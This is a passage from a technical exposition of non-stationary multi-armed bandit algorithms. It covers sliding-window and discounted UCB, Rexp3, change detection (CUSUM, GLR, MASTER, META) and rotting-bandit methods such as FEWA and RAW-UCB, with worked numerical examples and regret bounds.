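Garivier and Moulines combined the window with a confidence bound in a rule called sliding-window UCB. It works like UCB1 but uses a different index in round t,

index = average reward of the arm in the last w rounds + √(ξ ln(min(t, w)) / n),

where n is the number of times the learner played the arm in those w rounds. The constant ξ sets the width of the bonus. The proof requires ξ to be above 1/2, and the simulations used exactly 1/2.

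The window covers the last w rounds, not the last w plays of each arm. If the learner stops playing an arm, that arm's observations expire one by one and its bonus grows, so the learner has to try it again within about w rounds. These checks let the learner discover that a poor arm has improved, but they lose reward even when nothing changes. Suppose A always gives a reward of 0.6 and B always gives 0.5, without noise, and ξ is 1/2. Over 10,000 rounds, the approximate loss in reward is as follows.

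| Observations kept | Plays of B | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Last 100 rounds | 2,900 | 290 |
| Last 1,000 rounds | 1,300 | 130 |
| All | 310 | 31 |

With a fixed window, the algorithm keeps playing B at the same rate forever, so regret eventually grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Guarantees of slower growth require the user to set a longer window for a longer horizon.

For payoffs that jump, Garivier and Moulines bound the number of times the learner plays an arm while it is inferior. The two main parts of the bound are

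(T/w) × 4ξ ln(w)/Δ² + w(L − 1),

where Δ is the smallest gap between that arm and the best arm during the rounds in which it is inferior. The first part is the cost of replay. Once an arm has 4ξ ln(w)/Δ² plays in the window, its bonus is at most Δ/2, which is usually enough to show that the arm is inferior. The second part is the cost of delay. For up to w rounds after each of the L − 1 jumps, the window mixes old and new rewards, and the learner may choose badly throughout.

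A longer window reduces the first part and increases the second. To balance them, Garivier and Moulines set

w = 2√(T ln(T)/(L − 1)),

which gives a bound of order √((L − 1) T log T) on the plays of each inferior arm. With two jumps in 10,000 rounds, the window is 429. The user has to know both the horizon and the number of jumps. If jumps instead arrive at a known rate of r per round, the window is 2√(ln(1/r)/r), or 166 rounds for one jump per 1,000 rounds. It no longer depends on the horizon, but regret is then proportional to T.

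The bound has two weaknesses. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) gives its sum over all arms a factor of K, whereas the lower bound contains only √K. The tuning formula also leaves out Δ, although the first part of the bound, which covers replays, grows as 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.1 and a window of 429 rounds, that part allows more plays per window than the window has rounds, so it guarantees nothing. Arms that are close together need longer windows. In their simulation with two jumps in 10,000 rounds, Garivier and Moulines used a window of about 1,214.

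### Discounted UCB

Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed a gradual version called discounted UCB, for which Garivier and Moulines later proved a regret bound. The learner keeps two numbers for each arm, a count N and a reward total S. After one play of each arm, it repeats these steps in every round:

1. Compute the index S/N + 2√(ξ ln(n)/N) for every arm, where n is the sum of all the counts.
2. Play the arm with the highest index.
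3. Multiply N and S by γ for every arm, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.
4. Add 1 to the count of the arm just played, and add its reward to that arm's total.

While an arm goes unplayed, its N and S shrink together, so its average stays the same and only its bonus grows. With γ = 0.98, 100 rounds without a play reduce N to 13% of its earlier value and make the bonus 2.7 times as large.

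For an arm played in every round, a discount factor γ produces about the same lag and noise as a window of 2/(1 − γ) rounds, so γ = 0.98 corresponds to a window of 100. When A falls from 0.6 to 0.3, its discounted average drops below 0.5 after 21 rounds, compared with 34 for the windowed average, because discounting gives the newest observations the most weight. However, if the learner kept playing A for 100 rounds after the fall, rewards from before the fall would still carry 13% of the weight in the discounted average, while the window would no longer contain any of them.

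The bonus has a factor of 2 in front because old observations never disappear completely. Half of it covers noise and half covers the error from outdated rewards. The larger bonus makes the learner play worse arms more often. With fixed payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, ξ = 1/2 and γ = 0.98, it plays the worse arm in about 41% of rounds, compared with 29% for a window of 100.

For payoffs that jump, the tuning formula is

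γ = 1 − √((L − 1)/T)/4,

or 0.9965 for two jumps in 10,000 rounds. The bound on plays of each inferior arm is of order √((L − 1) T) log T, slightly worse than for the window. Discounting needs less memory, however. It stores two numbers per arm, while the window rule has to store the last w choices and rewards.

### Tuning both rules for drift

The formulas above count jumps, which makes them unsuitable for payoffs that drift. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, tune the same methods for a variation budget V. They set

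w = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3) and γ = 1 − 1/w.

V/T is the most the means can move per round on average, so this is the earlier formula for K arms with V/T in place of d and without the noise factor s^(2/3). For two arms, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, the window is 585 rounds and the discount factor is 0.9983.

With this tuning, discounted UCB has regret of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) log T. Wei and Srivastava remove the logarithm by combining the window with the bonus from a rule called MOSS. This bonus shrinks to zero once an arm has been played w/K times within the window, an equal share. The regret is then of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), the same as the lower bound. The user needs to know V/T, but not whether the change comes as drift or as jumps.

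### Rexp3

Rexp3 is the restart policy of Besbes and colleagues. It runs EXP3, the randomised rule for adversarial rewards, in batches of D rounds and erases everything between batches. Within a batch it works as follows:

1. At the start, give every arm a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play an arm with probability p = (1 − α) × (its share of the total weight) + α/K, so that a fraction α of the choices is spread evenly over all arms.
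3. Divide the reward by p, and multiply the weight of the arm just played by exp(α × reward / (pK)). Leave the other weights unchanged.

The division by p corrects for the fact that the learner sees some arms less often than others. The settings are

D = (K ln K)^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3) and α = √(K ln(K) / ((e − 1)D)),

with α capped at 1. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, a batch lasts 518 rounds and α is 0.039. If the first play in a batch brings a reward of 1, that arm's weight rises from 1 to 1.04 and its probability from 0.50 to 0.51. Later, if an arm's probability has fallen to about 2%, close to the minimum, a reward of 1 multiplies its weight by about 2.7.

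The regret is of order (K log K × V)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and the user has to know both T and V. Besbes and colleagues simulated two arms whose mean rewards followed sine waves, keeping V at 3 and varying T from 3,000 to 40,000 rounds. Averaged over 20,000 repetitions, regret grew like T^0.70, close to the theoretical T^0.67.

Restarts are a crude way to forget. The learner returns to equal probabilities at the start of every batch, even if nothing has changed, and Wei and Srivastava point out that regret builds up quickly around these restarts. But if the payoffs jump in the middle of a batch, the learner keeps the weights it built up from the old payoffs until the batch ends.

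The settings for two arms and 10,000 rounds compare as follows.

| Method | Two jumps | Variation budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | w = 429 | w = 585 |
| Discounted UCB | γ = 0.9965 | γ = 0.9983 |
| Rexp3 | no separate formula | D = 518, α = 0.039 |

### Checking the window against logged data

The user's guess about the rate of change may be wrong, and the user can check it against the learner's log. For each play, the user takes the reward and subtracts the learner's estimate for that arm just before the play.

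If the window is too long, the average of these differences keeps the same sign for long stretches. With a window of 630 and a mean that falls by 0.001 per round, they average about −0.3 for as long as the drift continues. After a single jump, the average difference starts at the size of the jump and shrinks to zero over the next w plays. A window that is too long also makes the confidence bound unreliable. At 630 observations, the sliding-window bonus with ξ = 1/2 is 0.07, much less than the lag of 0.3.

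If the window is too short, the differences average about zero, but the estimates swing widely and the learner keeps switching between arms. Suppose two arms' means differ by 0.1 and their noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s = 0.5. Estimates from 16 plays of each arm put them in the wrong order about 29% of the time, compared with about 13% for 63 plays of each. To check whether the swings are only noise, the user can compare estimates from successive non-overlapping windows, which typically differ by about s√(2/w) if the mean is constant. If they differ by no more than that, the log contains no evidence that the window needs to be so short.

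The user can also try several windows on the same log, predict each reward from the observations before it, and compare the average squared errors. In the example with s = 0.5 and d = 0.001, the expected squared error is 0.292 for a window of 6, 0.255 for 63, 0.256 for 126 and 0.350 for 630. The comparison quickly rules out the shortest and longest windows, but distinguishing 63 from 126 would take thousands of plays. It also requires an arm the learner played often, so it provides little information about how fast neglected arms change.

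### How the methods compare in experiments

In *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017) tested all three methods on simulated arms with yes-or-no rewards. In every round, each arm's success probability had a small, constant chance of being replaced by a new random number between 0 and 1. They tuned the methods using the horizon and the number of changes, and averaged the regret over 1,000 trials. They then fitted the curve at^b + c to the regret after t rounds, where b = 1 means that regret grows in proportion to time.

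They also used a log of clicks on Yahoo! news articles, with five articles as the arms. To reconstruct how each article's popularity changed, they averaged its click rate over periods of 5,000 time steps, each step lasting about a second.

| Method | b, simulated arms | b, Yahoo! clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted UCB | 0.89 | 1 |
| Rexp3 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Sliding-window UCB | 0.84 | 1 |

On the click data, none of the three methods got closer to the best article as time passed, and the result was the same with 100 articles. Liu and colleagues were promoting two rules of their own, which restart when they detect a change. These had exponents of 0.72 and 0.69 on the simulated arms, and 0.69 and 0.79 on the five articles. Some of the difference is expected because a learner with a fixed window or discount factor keeps losing reward to replay even during long stretches without change.

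The exponents describe how fast regret grows, not how large it is. In most of the experiments in *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2020), which ran for 100,000 rounds, Rexp3 did worse than the other methods, including discounted and sliding-window UCB. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) reports results for similar methods. Over 20,000 rounds, a sliding-window rule lost an average of 826 units of reward and EXP3.S, which is similar to Rexp3, lost 1,083, across 20,000 random problems with five arms.

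An algorithm that uses its full history can still react quickly to some changes. In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, one arm's success probability rose from 0.4 to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000, while the best of the other arms stayed at 0.5. Ordinary UCB1 responded very quickly to the rise because it had rarely played that arm, so the arm's bonus was still large. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the arm that was now best. Discounted and sliding-window UCB adjusted quickly both times.

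### Weighted estimates for related arms

So far, each arm has had its own estimate. In a linear bandit, arms have known features, and an arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown and may drift, but all arms share them, so playing one arm also gives information about the others. The learner estimates the weights by regression on past rewards and can apply a window or discount factor to that regression.

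Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu derived a regret bound for the windowed version in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2019). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is of order wV + pT/√w, where w is the window length, T is the number of rounds, p is the number of features, and V is an upper limit on the total change in the weights. The first term comes from lag and the second from noise. With the best window length, the bound grows as T^(2/3).

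However, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, report that this proof had a technical gap, as did similar proofs for discounting and restarts. The corrected bounds grow like T^(3/4). Over a million rounds with V = 1, ignoring constants and the number of features, that raises the guaranteed regret from 10,000 to about 32,000. The bounds for separate arms avoid this difficulty because the expected value of an arm's windowed average lies between the lowest and highest means in the window, so its lag cannot exceed the total change within the window. A regression's lag is harder to bound because the regression combines past weights in a more complicated way.

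Wang and colleagues also simplify the discounted version. Unlike earlier analyses, theirs bounds the errors from drift and noise on the same scale, so their algorithm maintains one matrix of past observations instead of two. Its regret still grows like T^(3/4). For a wider class of models that includes yes-or-no rewards such as clicks, they improve the guarantee for discounted methods from T^(4/5) to T^(3/4), or from about 63,000 to 32,000 over a million rounds. The lower bound for drifting linear bandits grows like T^(2/3), so further improvement may be possible.

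## Adapting when the rate of change is unknown

A window, discount factor or restart interval works well only if the user's guess about the rate of change is roughly right. Wang (2022), in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback*, notes that the regret of a restart policy can grow in proportion to the horizon T if the variation budget is misjudged. Cheung and colleagues address this problem by running several settings side by side and shifting weight to those that do well. Wang reports that this adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the regret. At T = 10,000, T^(3/4) is 1,000, compared with a rate of 585 for two arms and a known budget of 1. Other methods monitor the rewards for evidence of change and restart when they find it.

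### A detector for one arm

A change detector compares an arm's recent rewards with its earlier ones and raises an alarm when chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a classic example. Suppose that arm A succeeds with probability 0.6 and the user wants to know if this falls to 0.4 or lower. The detector keeps a score for the arm:

1. Start the score at 0.
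2. After each play of the arm, add 1 for a failure or subtract 1 for a success, but never go below 0.
3. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

While the success probability is 0.6, the score tends to fall by 0.2 per play, so it stays near zero. At 0.3 it rises by 0.4 per play and soon reaches h. A long run of bad luck can also take it to h, which is a false alarm. The average number of plays before a false alarm is

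15(1.5^h − 1) − 5h,

and the average delay after a fall to 0.3, if the score was at zero, is about (h − 0.75)/0.4 plays.

| Threshold h | Plays before a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm in 10,000 plays | Delay after a fall to 0.3 | Delay after a fall to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | over 99% | 23 | 40 |
| 20 | 49,800 | 18% | 48 | 90 |
| 28 | 1.28 million | 0.8% | 68 | 130 |

Raising the threshold by one point adds 2.5 plays to the delay after a fall to 0.3, but multiplies the time between false alarms by about 1.5. If the change is large, a higher threshold therefore makes false alarms much rarer with little added delay. Small changes take much longer to detect. With a threshold of 20, the average delay is 420 plays after a fall to 0.5 and about 2,800 after a fall to 0.55.

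In the earlier example, A falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after 1,000 rounds while B stays at 0.5. A learner with this detector loses about 10 units of reward before the alarm. If it then restarts UCB1 from scratch, it loses about 26 more over the next 1,000 rounds, for a total of about 36. UCB1 without a detector loses 65.

This version of CUSUM requires the arm's old mean and a guess at the size of the fall. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test requires neither. It tries every point at which the arm's record since the last restart could be split in two, and measures how much better two separate means fit the data than one. If the best split improves the fit by more than a threshold, the test raises an alarm. Trying every split takes more computing time, and the time per test grows with the length of the record.

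### Watching the rejected arms

A detector can only use rewards that the learner collects, so most detection methods make the learner play every arm occasionally, including arms it has rejected. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that works with many learners and detectors. It plays each arm once at regular intervals and otherwise follows a learner designed for fixed payoffs. If the detector signals a change in any arm, the procedure erases the records of all arms and starts again.

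The detector uses every reward, but the learner ignores those from forced plays. Between restarts the learner therefore behaves as it would on fixed arms, and its regret guarantee still holds. If that guarantee is of order √(KT log T), the whole procedure has regret of order √(KLT log T), provided the changes are far enough apart for the detector to detect each one. In simulations, Huang and colleagues found that the procedure still did well when changes came closer together, because after missing one change it tended to detect a later one.

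More forced plays shorten the delay but lose more reward. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.6 throughout, while B starts at 0.4 and later rises to 0.7. For B, the detector adds 1 for a success and subtracts 1 for a failure, so with a threshold of 20 it again takes 48 observations on average to detect the rise. If forced plays take up 10% of the rounds, B gets one every 20 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds without a change, these plays of B lose 100 units of reward. After the rise, 48 observations take 960 rounds, and the learner loses up to 96 units by staying with A. Halving the forced plays reduces the first loss to 50 but raises the second to 192.

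If one such change occurs every 10,000 rounds, the best share of rounds to spend exploring is about 10%. With four changes, it is about 20%. In general, the best share grows with the square root of the number of changes per round. So a detector removes the need to choose a window, but the user still has to know L to set the exploration rate.

### Exploring less after a long calm

GLR-klUCB, which combines the GLR test with a variant of UCB, avoids this by exploring more after each alarm. The number of alarms so far takes the place of the unknown number of changes. Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, instead reduce exploration as time passes since the last alarm. If one round of forced plays starts u rounds after a restart, the next starts at

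(√u + K/(2c))²,

where c is a constant that the user sets. With two arms and c = 1, forced plays start in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After t rounds, they take up a share of about c/√t.

Over a segment of s rounds, the learner makes about 2c√s forced plays. The sum over L segments is largest when they are equally long, so the total is at most 2c√(LT). The delay in detecting a change is also proportional to √s, plus a fixed amount. The regret from forced plays and from delays therefore has the right order even if the user doesn't know L. Li and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(KLT log T) with either the GLR test or a simpler detector that compares the two halves of an arm's recent record.

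However, the delay grows with the length of the calm period before a change. After 10,000 calm rounds, another 48 forced observations of B would take nearly 12,000 rounds with c = 1 and about 2,000 with c = 5.

The proof also assumes that each segment is long enough relative to the one before, and the simpler detector needs a lower limit on the size of the changes. The simpler detector's theoretical settings are very cautious. In one simulation of 20,000 rounds, where some arm's mean moved by 0.6 at every change, the formula gives a window of about 700 observations per arm, but Li and colleagues used 200. With five segments, the simpler detector with diminishing exploration had the lowest regret of the methods compared. On rewards based on Yahoo! clicks, with six arms and nine segments, three detection methods had similar or lower regret with diminishing exploration than with their usual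 exploration schemes.

### Counting only changes of the best arm

AdSwitch, by Auer, Gajane and Ortner, reached regret of order √(KLT), up to logarithmic factors, without knowing L. As Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022) describe it in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, AdSwitch keeps a set of good arms that could still be the best and plays them in turn. When an arm's average is low enough to rule it out, the algorithm moves it to a set of bad arms, which it tests from time to time. If it detects a change in any arm's mean, it returns all arms to the good set and starts over.

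Many changes do not require a restart, because a poor arm can improve slightly, or the best arm can get slightly worse, without changing which arm is best. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' version, ArmSwitch, restarts only after it has found that no single arm was best for the whole period since the last restart. Its regret is of order √(KT(S + 1)), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of times the best arm changes. The user does not need to know S.

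Comparing two arms' average rewards can be misleading when the means keep changing, because the learner may have played one arm mostly in good periods and the other mostly in bad ones. ArmSwitch therefore picks arms at random with known probabilities and compares two arms' rewards over the same stretch of rounds, adjusting for those probabilities.

Its tests of bad arms vary in length. A test for a gap of size ε allows about 1/ε² plays of the arm and starts in any round with probability ε√(s/(KT)), where s is the number of the current episode, counting from 1. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and s = 1, a test for a gap of 1/4 takes about 16 plays and starts on average once every 566 rounds. A test for a gap of 1/16 takes about 256 plays and starts on average once every 2,263 rounds. A test ends early if the arm is clearly bad. Each restart raises s, so the learner tests more often in an environment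 that has already changed several times.

### Significant shifts

The best arm can change without much effect. If two headlines with almost equal click rates keep trading places, S is large, but a site that always shows the same one loses little. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, therefore count a change only when no arm is safe to keep playing. An arm becomes unsafe if its total regret over some stretch of n rounds reaches

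√(Kn),

which is about the regret that a learner could not avoid over n rounds even with fixed arms. A significant shift occurs when every arm has become unsafe since the last significant shift. With two arms, an arm that is 0.1 behind becomes unsafe after 200 rounds, so a reversal that lasts only 100 rounds does not count.

Suppose the horizon is 10,000 rounds. In the first half, A leads B by 0.1, except during four widely spaced stretches of 100 rounds each, when B leads by 0.1. In the second half, B leads by 0.1 throughout. Both means also rise or fall together on 40 other occasions. The three ways of counting divide the horizon as follows.

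| What counts as a change | Method | Stretches | √(K × stretches × T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in an arm's mean | AdSwitch | 50 | 1,000 |
| A change of the best arm | ArmSwitch | 10 | 447 |
| A significant shift | META | 2 | 200 |

After each restart, the learner has to compare all arms again, which adds about √(Kn) to its regret over the next n rounds. The total over all restarts is at most the figure in the last column. Restarting after harmless changes makes the learner incur this regret repeatedly to find out what it already knew. In this example, a learner that always plays the worse arm loses only 1,000 units, so the rate based on all changes gives no useful guarantee. Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade (2025), in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits*, note that the order in the table always holds. There are never more significant shifts than changes of the best arm, and never more changes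 of the best arm than changes in total.

Counting significant shifts also gives the best rate for a variation budget V. If a stretch of n rounds ends in a significant shift, the arm that is best at its end must have been behind by at least √(K/n) at some point, or it would not have become unsafe. Its gap then closed, so some arm's mean moved by at least half that much. If the stretches are equally long, a budget V allows only about V^(2/3)(T/K)^(1/3) of them, which is about 17 for two arms, 10,000 rounds and V = 1. With that many stretches, √(K × stretches × T) becomes (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), the same order as the lower bound.

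Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, rules out arms as it goes and restarts only when it has ruled out every arm. It also schedules "replays" at random, during which it brings all arms back. Replays have lengths m = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a replay of length m can detect an average gap of about 1/√m. In round t after a restart, a replay of length m starts with probability 1/√(mt). At t = 2,500, this probability is 1 in 400 for a replay of 64 rounds and 1 in 1,600 for one of 1,024 rounds.

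Suk later proved that META also adapts to smooth drift. With two arms, T = 10,000 and λ = 1, the regret rate is 585 for β = 1 and 331 for β = 2. META comes within logarithmic factors of both rates without knowing β or λ. Earlier methods needed these values to limit the error from outdated rewards.

Those logarithmic factors are large. Suk and Kpotufe's main bound multiplies the 200 in the table by an unspecified constant and by log³ T, which is 781 at T = 10,000. A refinement reduces the logarithmic factor to about 22 for two arms, but even with a constant of 1, the bound is above 4,000 in an example where no learner can lose more than 1,000. Computing time is a second obstacle. Li and colleagues list it as growing with T² for META and ArmSwitch and with T⁴ for AdSwitch, and they could not finish simulating these three beyond 20,000 rounds.

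Ignoring changes that affect all arms equally makes sense for reward but is dangerous for harm. If the probability of injury rises from 4% to 6% for every arm, the ranking stays the same but every arm now exceeds a 5% limit. A user with a harm limit therefore has to detect changes in each arm's level of harm.

### MASTER and its thresholds

MASTER, by Wei and Luo, can wrap many existing learners, including UCB. Its guarantee is the smaller of the rate for L segments and the rate for a variation budget V, up to logarithmic factors, and it doesn't need to know L or V. In each round, the wrapped learner must supply an optimistic estimate of the best available reward, such as UCB's highest index.

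MASTER runs a bandit learner in blocks whose lengths are powers of two, from 2 rounds up to the horizon. One copy of the learner covers the whole block, and shorter copies start at random points within it. If the learner's regret grows like √T, a block of 1,024 rounds has 64 possible positions for a 16-round copy, each used with probability 1/8, so it contains about eight such copies. In each round, the shortest scheduled copy chooses the arm while the others pause. Because each short copy starts without data, it explores arms that the long copy has rejected.

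MASTER uses two tests to detect change. The first compares the average reward of a finished copy with the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. If the reward is much higher, an arm has probably improved. The second compares the optimistic estimates with the rewards over the whole block. If the rewards are much lower, the arms in use have probably got worse. MASTER restarts if either difference exceeds a threshold.

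Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli asked in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* whether either test can raise an alarm at realistic horizons. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference that each test compares with its threshold cannot exceed 1. But the thresholds the proof requires contain large constants and logarithms. At T = 100,000, the lowest possible threshold is about 35 for the first test and 12 for the second, so neither can raise an alarm.

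According to the paper's theorem, T must be at least 1.24 billion before the thresholds can be crossed. This figure holds for the first test under the paper's formulas, but the second test's threshold is only a third as high, and by the paper's own lemma that test can raise an alarm from about 80 million rounds. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for two arms, the paper gives a minimum of 143 billion. The formulas also give a horizon of about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds before MASTER's regret bound first beats the trivial one.

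The three researchers then simulated five arms over 100,000 rounds, with 4,000 runs per setting. In the first type of problem, randomly chosen arms moved by 0.1 to 0.4 at each change. In the second, the worst arm became the best by a margin of only 0.005 to 0.05. The table gives the average number of alarms.

| Method | 10 large changes | 101 large changes | 10 small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASTER | 0 | 0 | 0 |
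| GLR-klUCB | 8.3 | 69.5 | 1.2 |

MASTER's regret was close to that of a learner that restarted at random with probability 0.05 in every round. The methods with a GLR test had lower regret, including two that used no forced exploration. They missed most of the small changes, but missing a small change loses less reward per round than missing a large one.

The simulation kept MASTER's block length fixed, whereas the original algorithm starts with short blocks, so the regret comparison does not apply exactly to the original. The researchers who ran the simulation also develop the rival detection methods. But the tests raised no alarms because their thresholds were too high, which would be true under any simulation set-up. Lowering the thresholds could make the tests work, but Wei and Luo's proof would no longer apply.

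### The cost of not knowing the budget

Checking rejected arms reduces total reward even without noise, as the formula from Zhang's October 2026 preprint showed earlier. Zhang also gives a policy for the noiseless case, which requires knowing the variation budget V. The policy plays each arm once and permanently drops any arm whose reward is more than 2V below the best. No mean can move by more than V in total, so a dropped arm can never become the best. The policy then divides the remaining rounds into intervals. It plays each remaining arm once at the start of an interval, then plays the arm that gave the highest reward until the interval ends.

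Suppose A starts at 0.6, B starts at 0.5, V = 0.1 and T = 10,000. The policy then checks both arms every 200 rounds. It loses about 5 units if nothing changes, and is guaranteed to lose no more than 83 under any permitted changes. If B had started at 0.3, the policy could have dropped B after one play.

A learner that does not know V cannot safely drop any arm. Zhang proves that no such learner can stay within a constant factor of the best rate for every budget. Suppose the learner's regret is always at most C times the rate for a known budget. If nothing changes, that rate is about K, so checking arms can add at most about CK to its regret. With so few checks, its loss after one late improvement can be of order T/C. With a known budget, the rate for one such change is about √(KT). So T/C can be at most of order C√(KT), and C must be at least of order (T/K)^(1/4).

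For two arms, ignoring constants, this factor is 8 at T = 10,000 and 27 at T = 1,000,000. Zhang proves the result with a constant of 1/128, so it doesn't rule out matching the known-budget rates exactly until about 540 million rounds. The result shows how the penalty grows but doesn't give a useful estimate of its size at ordinary horizons.

This does not contradict the guarantees for META and MASTER. Their bounds include a term of order √T even when nothing changes. If rewards are noisy and the arms are close, a learner that knows that nothing will change can also have regret of that order, so adapting does not worsen the rate. Without noise, a learner with this knowledge only incurs the regret from playing each arm once, while a learner without it can incur much more. Zhang leaves open how often to check when noise is low and the budget is unknown.

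### Choosing between fixed forgetting and detection

When drift is steady, a window or a discount factor works better than a change detector. Suppose A's success probability starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.001 per play. Ignoring noise, the CUSUM score with a threshold of 20 stays at zero for the first 100 plays and reaches the threshold after about 240. By then the probability is 0.36, but A's average since the start is 0.48, an error of 0.12. The average over the last 63 plays would be off by only about 0.03. After the alarm, the detector restarts and the error builds up again.

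Change detection works better than a sliding window when jumps are rare and large. In the earlier example with fixed payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5, sliding-window UCB with a window of 100 loses about 290 units over 10,000 rounds. UCB1 with 10% forced exploration loses about 80, of which 31 come from its own exploration and 50 from the forced plays. A detection method can therefore lose some reward to a delay after a jump and an occasional false alarm and still do better.

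Detection fails if jumps come too close together. Li and colleagues tried 20,000 rounds split into 100 segments of 200 rounds. If an algorithm forces one play of an arm every 20 rounds, it gets 10 observations of that arm per segment, but the detector above needs 48. The detection methods that were given the number of changes explored heavily because there were so many, yet they still missed changes and had very high regret. Diminishing exploration did better because it left more rounds to UCB, but a short window is a reasonable alternative.

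A user who expects jumps but doesn't know how many can start with the GLR test combined with diminishing exploration. This combination has a regret guarantee of the right order and is practical at ordinary horizons. Before deployment, the user should simulate changes of the size that matters and measure the detection delay and false alarm rate, because the theoretical thresholds are often too conservative.

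Diminishing exploration is a poor choice if the user has to notice a change within a fixed time, as with a serious harm. A long period without change does not make a bad batch of a drug less likely tomorrow, but it makes the user slower to detect one. The user can instead set the exploration rate from the deadline. If the detector needs 48 observations and the deadline is 500 rounds, every arm needs a play about once every 10 rounds. With two arms, forced plays take up a fifth of all rounds. With ten arms they would take up every round, so the user would have to remove some arms, accept a longer delay or find another source of data on harm.

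## Arms that get steadily worse, get better, or recover

The methods above allow for changes in either direction, but sometimes the user knows the direction in advance. A listener tires of a song a little more each time it plays, while a machine-learning program usually gets more accurate with training. Learning is about as easy when rewards can only fall as when they are fixed, but it can be much harder, and sometimes impossible, when they can only rise.

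### Falling arms and the overestimation property

When the learner knows all the means of a set of rotting arms, the best policy is to play whichever arm has the highest next reward. Heidari, Kearns and Roth proved this for rested arms. Each arm gives its higher rewards before its lower ones, so this greedy policy collects the T highest rewards available.

If there is no noise, a learner that doesn't know the means can do nearly as well as one that does by playing the arm whose latest reward was highest. If rewards start between 0 and 1 and never drop by more than 1 at once, its total regret is at most K − 1 at any horizon.

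When rewards are noisy, the learner has to average several of them, and the older ones are out of date. A rotting arm's mean never rises, so apart from noise, any average of its recent rewards is at least as high as its next reward, and a longer window overstates the next reward by at least as much as a shorter one. For example, suppose an arm's mean was 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on its last three plays. The next mean is at most 0.4, while the average mean is 0.4 over the last play, 0.45 over the last two and 0.5 over all three.

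So if an arm's recent average reward is low, its next reward is low too, whichever window the learner averaged over. The learner can therefore use every window at once instead of guessing which one is right.

### FEWA

Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2019), in *Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones*, used this property in an algorithm called FEWA, short for "filtering on expanding window average". After one play of each arm, it follows these steps in every round:

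1. Start with all arms and a window of h = 1.
2. Average the last h rewards of every remaining arm.
3. Drop any arm whose average is more than 2c(h) below the highest average.
4. If a remaining arm has only h plays on record, play it. Otherwise, increase h by 1 and return to step 2.

The noise allowance is c(h) = √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/h), where σ measures the size of the noise and δ is a small error probability that shrinks as rounds pass. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5.

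The algorithm checks short windows first because the newest rewards are closest to the next one. If an arm's rewards have just fallen sharply, it is eliminated at a small window length h, before the average includes enough older, better rewards to mask the fall. Small differences between arms are only detectable in longer windows, where averaging leaves less noise. Each round starts again with all arms, so an eliminated arm can return once the others have become worse.

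### RAW-UCB

*Rotting adaptive window UCB*, or RAW-UCB, replaces the filter with a single index per arm. As *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* defines it, the index in round t is

index = the minimum over h of [average of the last h rewards + √(2ασ² ln(t)/h)],

where α is a constant that the user sets. The learner plays the arm with the highest index. Because of the overestimation property, each window gives a valid upper confidence bound on the next reward, so the learner can use the lowest of them.

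With σ = 0.5 and α = 4, the second term equals the bonus in UCB1. In the earlier example, A falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after 1,000 rounds while B stays at 0.5, without noise. RAW-UCB makes the same choices as UCB1 until the fall, because the longest window gives the lowest bound when an arm's rewards are constant. It plays A about 150 more times in the next 1,000 rounds. By round 2,000, A has given 750 rewards of 0.6 followed by 150 of 0.3, and A's bounds are as follows.

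| Window h | Average of A | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.23 | 1.53 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 150 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 300 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 900 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

The lowest sum comes from the window containing exactly the plays since the fall. RAW-UCB loses about 30 units of reward after the fall, compared with 65 for UCB1 and 26 for a UCB1 learner that starts with no data at the moment of the fall. RAW-UCB does this without a change detector or a window length set by the user.

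### Why the regret is of order √(KT)

Suppose the learner has played some arm h times more than the best policy would have. When RAW-UCB last chose that arm, the arm's mean reward, averaged over its previous h plays, was within two noise allowances (four for FEWA) of the best reward then available. Each allowance is proportional to √(ln(T)/h), so the h extra plays together lose at most an amount proportional to √(h ln T).

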